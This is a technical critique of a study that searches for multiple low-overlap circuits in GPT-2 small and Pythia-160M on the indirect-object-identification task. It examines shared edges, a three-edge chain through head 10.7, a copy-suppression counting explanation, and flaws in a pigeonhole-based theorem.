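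The completeness term makes such a pair hard to find because it rewards a sheaf whose removal breaks the model, and removing only one of the two circuits wouldn't break it. If adding edges never spoiled a working circuit, any sheaf whose removal breaks the model would have to contain at least one edge of every other circuit that can do the task. The completeness term would then favor circuits that overlap a little, while the penalty favors as little overlap as possible. In real networks, extra edges do sometimes spoil a circuit, so the argument isn't strict, but it gives a reason to expect a small set of shared edges.

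### Twenty circuits and what they share

Chen and colleagues then ran twenty searches per task, with and without the penalty. For IOI the results were:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per sheaf | 987 | 928.5 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all twenty | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one | 6,560 | 7,382 |

Even the worst IOI sheaf found with the penalty scores 98.8%, and the worst sheaf on any task scores 82%. On the tasks other than IOI, between 9 and 37 edges appear in all twenty sheaves found with the penalty. The researchers take these small intersections as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

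Part of the decline comes from the measure, as with the repeated ACDC runs. If each search had a 90% chance of keeping an edge, that edge would have only a 12% chance of appearing in all twenty sheaves. The paper doesn't report how many edges appear in at least 15 of the 20, which would be more informative.

Eleven edges in common is far more than chance would produce. Twenty random sets of this size would have, on average, about 10⁻²⁶ edges common to all of them. Random sets would also cover about 14,300 edges in total, while the sheaves cover only 7,382. To fit into that many edges, the sheaves must share at least 80 edges per pair on average, about three times the chance level.

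The intersection also stops shrinking. It reaches 11 edges with the sixteenth sheaf, and the last four searches remove none of them, even though the search penalizes reused edges. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues write that one can interpret the shared edges as "a set of highly robust or essentially indispensable components", which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that there are no such components.

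They repeated the searches on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. With the penalty, twenty IOI sheaves had 39 edges in common out of 11,470, and on other tasks the common set ranged from 4 to 87 edges. The pattern of large unions and small intersections therefore isn't unique to GPT-2 small. But the Pythia sheaves are larger and less accurate. The IOI sheaves average 2,215 edges and 79.6% accuracy, and average accuracy with the penalty is at most 93.1% on any task. Circuits that get a fifth of the answers wrong are weaker evidence that a model contains several faithful circuits. The Pythia results also don't include pairwise overlaps.

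### From eleven edges to three

The small set of edges that the sheaves share accounts for most of their accuracy. Chen and colleagues intersected more and more IOI sheaves, kept only edges on a path from input to output, and ran what was left with everything else set to zero. With 11 edges left, accuracy was still above 90%. The average sheaf has over 900 other edges, which add less than ten percentage points of accuracy but account for nearly all of the structural difference between sheaves.

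The other edges still account for ten points of accuracy, and they may affect how strongly the model favors the right name. But the circuits look more like one small core with variable surroundings than twenty separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a copying task, where the edges that most circuits shared recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

An exhaustive search within the 11 edges then produced a sheaf with only three, which form a single chain:

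1. from the input to the first MLP block,
2. from that block to the value input of attention head 10.7,
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

Alone, this chain gets 86.7% of the IOI sentences right. When the researchers removed its edges from the sheaves they had found earlier, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to chance. When they excluded the three edges before searching, DiscoGP found no IOI sheaf with accuracy above 80%.

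That looks like a core in the plainest sense. Chen and colleagues nevertheless deny it, for two reasons.

The core is no longer necessary when IOI is split into its two sentence orders, ABBA and BABA. Separate searches that excluded the three core edges found circuits for each order that the paper describes as highly functional, with less than 3.5% of the edges.

However, splitting the sentences makes the task easier. In every ABBA sentence the answer is the first name, and in every BABA sentence it is the second. A circuit for one order can therefore succeed by always choosing the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice, but this wouldn't work on the mixed task. The result shows that the model can pick out a first or a second name without the three edges, not that it can do IOI without them. Franco and colleagues had already found signals in GPT-2 small that seem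 to mark the receiver in BABA sentences as the second item.

Testing each circuit on the other order would show whether it relies on position or detects repetition. The first kind should get nearly everything wrong, while the second should still work. Chen and colleagues don't report this test.

The second reason comes from removing the edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
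|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP to value input of 10.7 | 99.9% |
| 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| First MLP to value input of 10.7, and 10.7 to output | 31.6% |
| Input to first MLP, and 10.7 to output | 31.4% |
| Input to first MLP, and first MLP to value input of 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing one edge does almost nothing, so no single edge is indispensable. Removing any two is disastrous.

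This is hard to explain. The three edges form a chain, so removing any one of them breaks it, and removing a second can matter only through what that edge does outside the chain. For example, once the edge from 10.7 to the output is gone, the head can affect the answer only through the few components that come after it. Yet changing one part of its value input then lowers accuracy by 68 points. The resulting accuracy of 31% is worse than guessing, because the damaged model ranks the *wrong* name above the right one more than two thirds of the time.

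The figures are also hard to reconcile with earlier work on the same head. Wang and colleagues found that disrupting 10.7's direct effect on the output made the model favour the right name more strongly. They used values from other sentences instead of zeros, which may explain some of the difference. But Chen and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and someone should rerun the experiment before relying heavily on it.

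### Getting the right name by counting

Head 10.7 is an unexpected head to find at the centre of an IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues classed it as one of the two negative name movers, which work against the right answer. Yet a chain through it gives the right answer 86.7% of the time, which needs explaining.

The chain probably counts the names. This is an inference from published work on the head, and Chen and colleagues don't analyse what the three edges compute.

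The chain supplies only the head's value input. The query and key inputs are zero, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this route, from a token through the first MLP block and the values of head 10.7 to the output scores. They calculated how each token in GPT-2's vocabulary affects the score of every token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most. The effect is stronger for names. In a similar calculation by Wang and colleagues, a name's own score was among the five that fell most in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also classifies both negative name movers as heads that suppress names, again based on their weights.

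Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has 14 tokens if the comma counts as one. Suppose that full attention to a name would lower its own score by a and the other name's score by b. With a fourteenth of the attention on each token, the scores change as follows:

- "Mary" falls by (a + 2b)/14, because Mary occurs once and John twice.
- "John" falls by (2a + b)/14.

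"Mary" comes out ahead by (a − b)/14, which is positive as long as a name suppresses itself more than it suppresses the other. The chain gives the right answer because the wrong name occurs twice and so is suppressed twice. It would fail for some pairs of names, for instance if "Mary" suppressed itself more than twice as strongly as "John" did. Such pairs could account for some of the 13.3% of sentences the chain gets wrong.

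Head 10.7 works quite differently in the intact model, where it does have a query. If earlier layers predict a word that already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score, which keeps the model from giving repeated words too high a probability. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They tested the account on ordinary web text by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of the head's effect remained.

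On an IOI sentence, the name movers in layer 9 have already raised the score of "Mary" by the time head 10.7 runs, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. This works against the right answer in the full model. In the three-edge sheaf, setting the head's query and key inputs to zero reverses its role, and it becomes the only source of the right answer.

(GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, has a negative head that really does attend to the repeated name and lower its score, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports. In that model the head helps with IOI. But it gets there by attending to the right token, which the three-edge sheaf can't do.)

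If the counting account is correct, names that don't occur in the sentence receive no direct suppression, so the chain should rank many of them above both "Mary" and "John". The full model, by contrast, gives the right name a probability of 49% on average. A measure such as KL divergence would show this difference immediately, but task accuracy can't because it compares only two names.

Another test is to add a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". Both names then occur twice, so the chain's accuracy should fall to about 50%. The full model also does worse, but it still ranked the right name higher in 77% of cases when Wang and colleagues tried this. With two extra mentions of Mary, the chain should rank "John" higher.

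The three-edge sheaf therefore shows that a circuit can do the task and still be far from matching the model. It is very small, it beats guessing by a wide margin, and the rest of the model fails without it, but it probably isn't how GPT-2 small does the task.

The same doubt applies to the larger sheaves, but less strongly. All twenty IOI sheaves found with the penalty contain the chain's three edges, because the chain comes from their intersection, and they perform near chance without it. Head 10.7 may also receive query and key inputs in these sheaves, so its attention need not be even. But the fidelity term rewards only the right answer, so it does not discourage this kind of shortcut.

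A useful control, which the paper doesn't include, would be to train a sheaf for something the model doesn't do, such as giving the *repeated* name in IOI sentences. With more than 32,000 switches to set, the search might well succeed. If it did, an accuracy of 100% would reflect the flexibility of the search more than the model. Conmy and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in 2023, when some searches improved their scores even on a network with shuffled weights.

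### A theorem about colliding sums

Chen and colleagues propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis to explain why low-overlap circuits should exist, and they prove a theorem in support of it. According to the hypothesis, a model has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output.

The proof first approximates a circuit's effect on the output as a sum over the edges it keeps, where each edge e contributes a fixed amount J_e(x) on prompt x. The proof assumes that the error of this linear approximation is at most some small η.

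Next comes the pigeonhole principle. Imagine six edges, of which a circuit keeps three. There are 20 such circuits. If the output is a single number and rounding leaves only ten possible values, at least two circuits must land on the same value. In general, let the graph have E edges and let circuits keep s of them. The output consists of D numbers, where D is the number of prompts times the number of scores read off on each. If no edge changes any score by more than B, and the grid has spacing δ, the number of cells is at most

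K = ( ⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1 )^D

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. There are C(E, s) circuits, the number of ways to choose s edges from E. If C(E, s) is larger than K, two different circuits fall into the same cell, and their totals differ by at most δ on every score.

To make sure that the two circuits also have little overlap, the proof needs the cells to be crowded. Let V be the number of circuits whose IoU with a given circuit exceeds some limit τ. If a cell holds more than V + 1 circuits, they can't all be close relatives, so at least one pair has an IoU of τ or less. The average cell is crowded enough if

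C(E, s) / K > 1 + V

The last step uses the margin, the gap between the model's highest and second-highest scores. If "Mary" scores 15 and the next word scores 12, the margin is 3, and changing each score by less than 1.5 cannot change which word scores highest. So if both circuits' scores stay within half the margin of the full model's scores, both circuits give the model's answer every time.

Each step of the proof is sound given its assumptions, but the margin step requires each circuit to be close to the full model, and the collision shows only that the two circuits are close to each other. The pigeonhole principle doesn't rule out two circuits that agree perfectly because both produce the same useless output.

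Chen and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the scores of any pruned circuit lie within δ of the full model's. If this were true of every circuit, even an empty one would be faithful, and no collision would be needed. The theorem therefore assumes that sparse circuits reproduce the model, which is what one would want it to explain.

(The formula in the proof also adds the kept edges' contributions to the *full* model's output, so that keeping no edges at all would leave that output unchanged. Subtracting the contributions of the removed edges would repair this and leave the collision intact.)

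The linear approximation is also doubtful. It is reasonable for small changes around the full model, but a sheaf removes about 97% of the edges, and the three-edge sheaf removes nearly all of them. The effects in the removal table, if accurate, don't look additive either. If removing each edge lowered the right name's score by a fixed amount, removing all three should do clearly more harm than removing two, but it doesn't.

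The proof's counting is also a problem. The proof draws one edge for each component's contribution to the residual stream, so its graph of GPT-2 small has 12 layers times 13 components, or 156 edges, instead of the 32,491 in the experiments. The largest number of circuits of one size is C(156, 78), about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Even in the most favourable nontrivial case, where rounding leaves three possible values per score, there are more cells than circuits of any one size once D, the number of scores, reaches 96. Scoring two names on 48 prompts is enough to reach that. The proof's definition of the margin uses a score for every word in the vocabulary, so even a single prompt puts D far above 96.

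The condition for low overlap is much harder to meet. With circuits of ten components and a limit of τ = 0.1, two random circuits overlap by more than the limit about 13% of the time. V is therefore about 13% of all circuits, and the inequality holds only if there are at most seven cells. With three values per score, two scores make nine cells, so the theorem guarantees a low-overlap pair of such circuits only when the task consists of one score on one prompt.

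The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so low-overlap circuits may exist even when it fails. A version of the proof for the full graph of 32,491 edges would include far more circuits, but it would still need a separate argument that any of the colliding circuits behave like the model.
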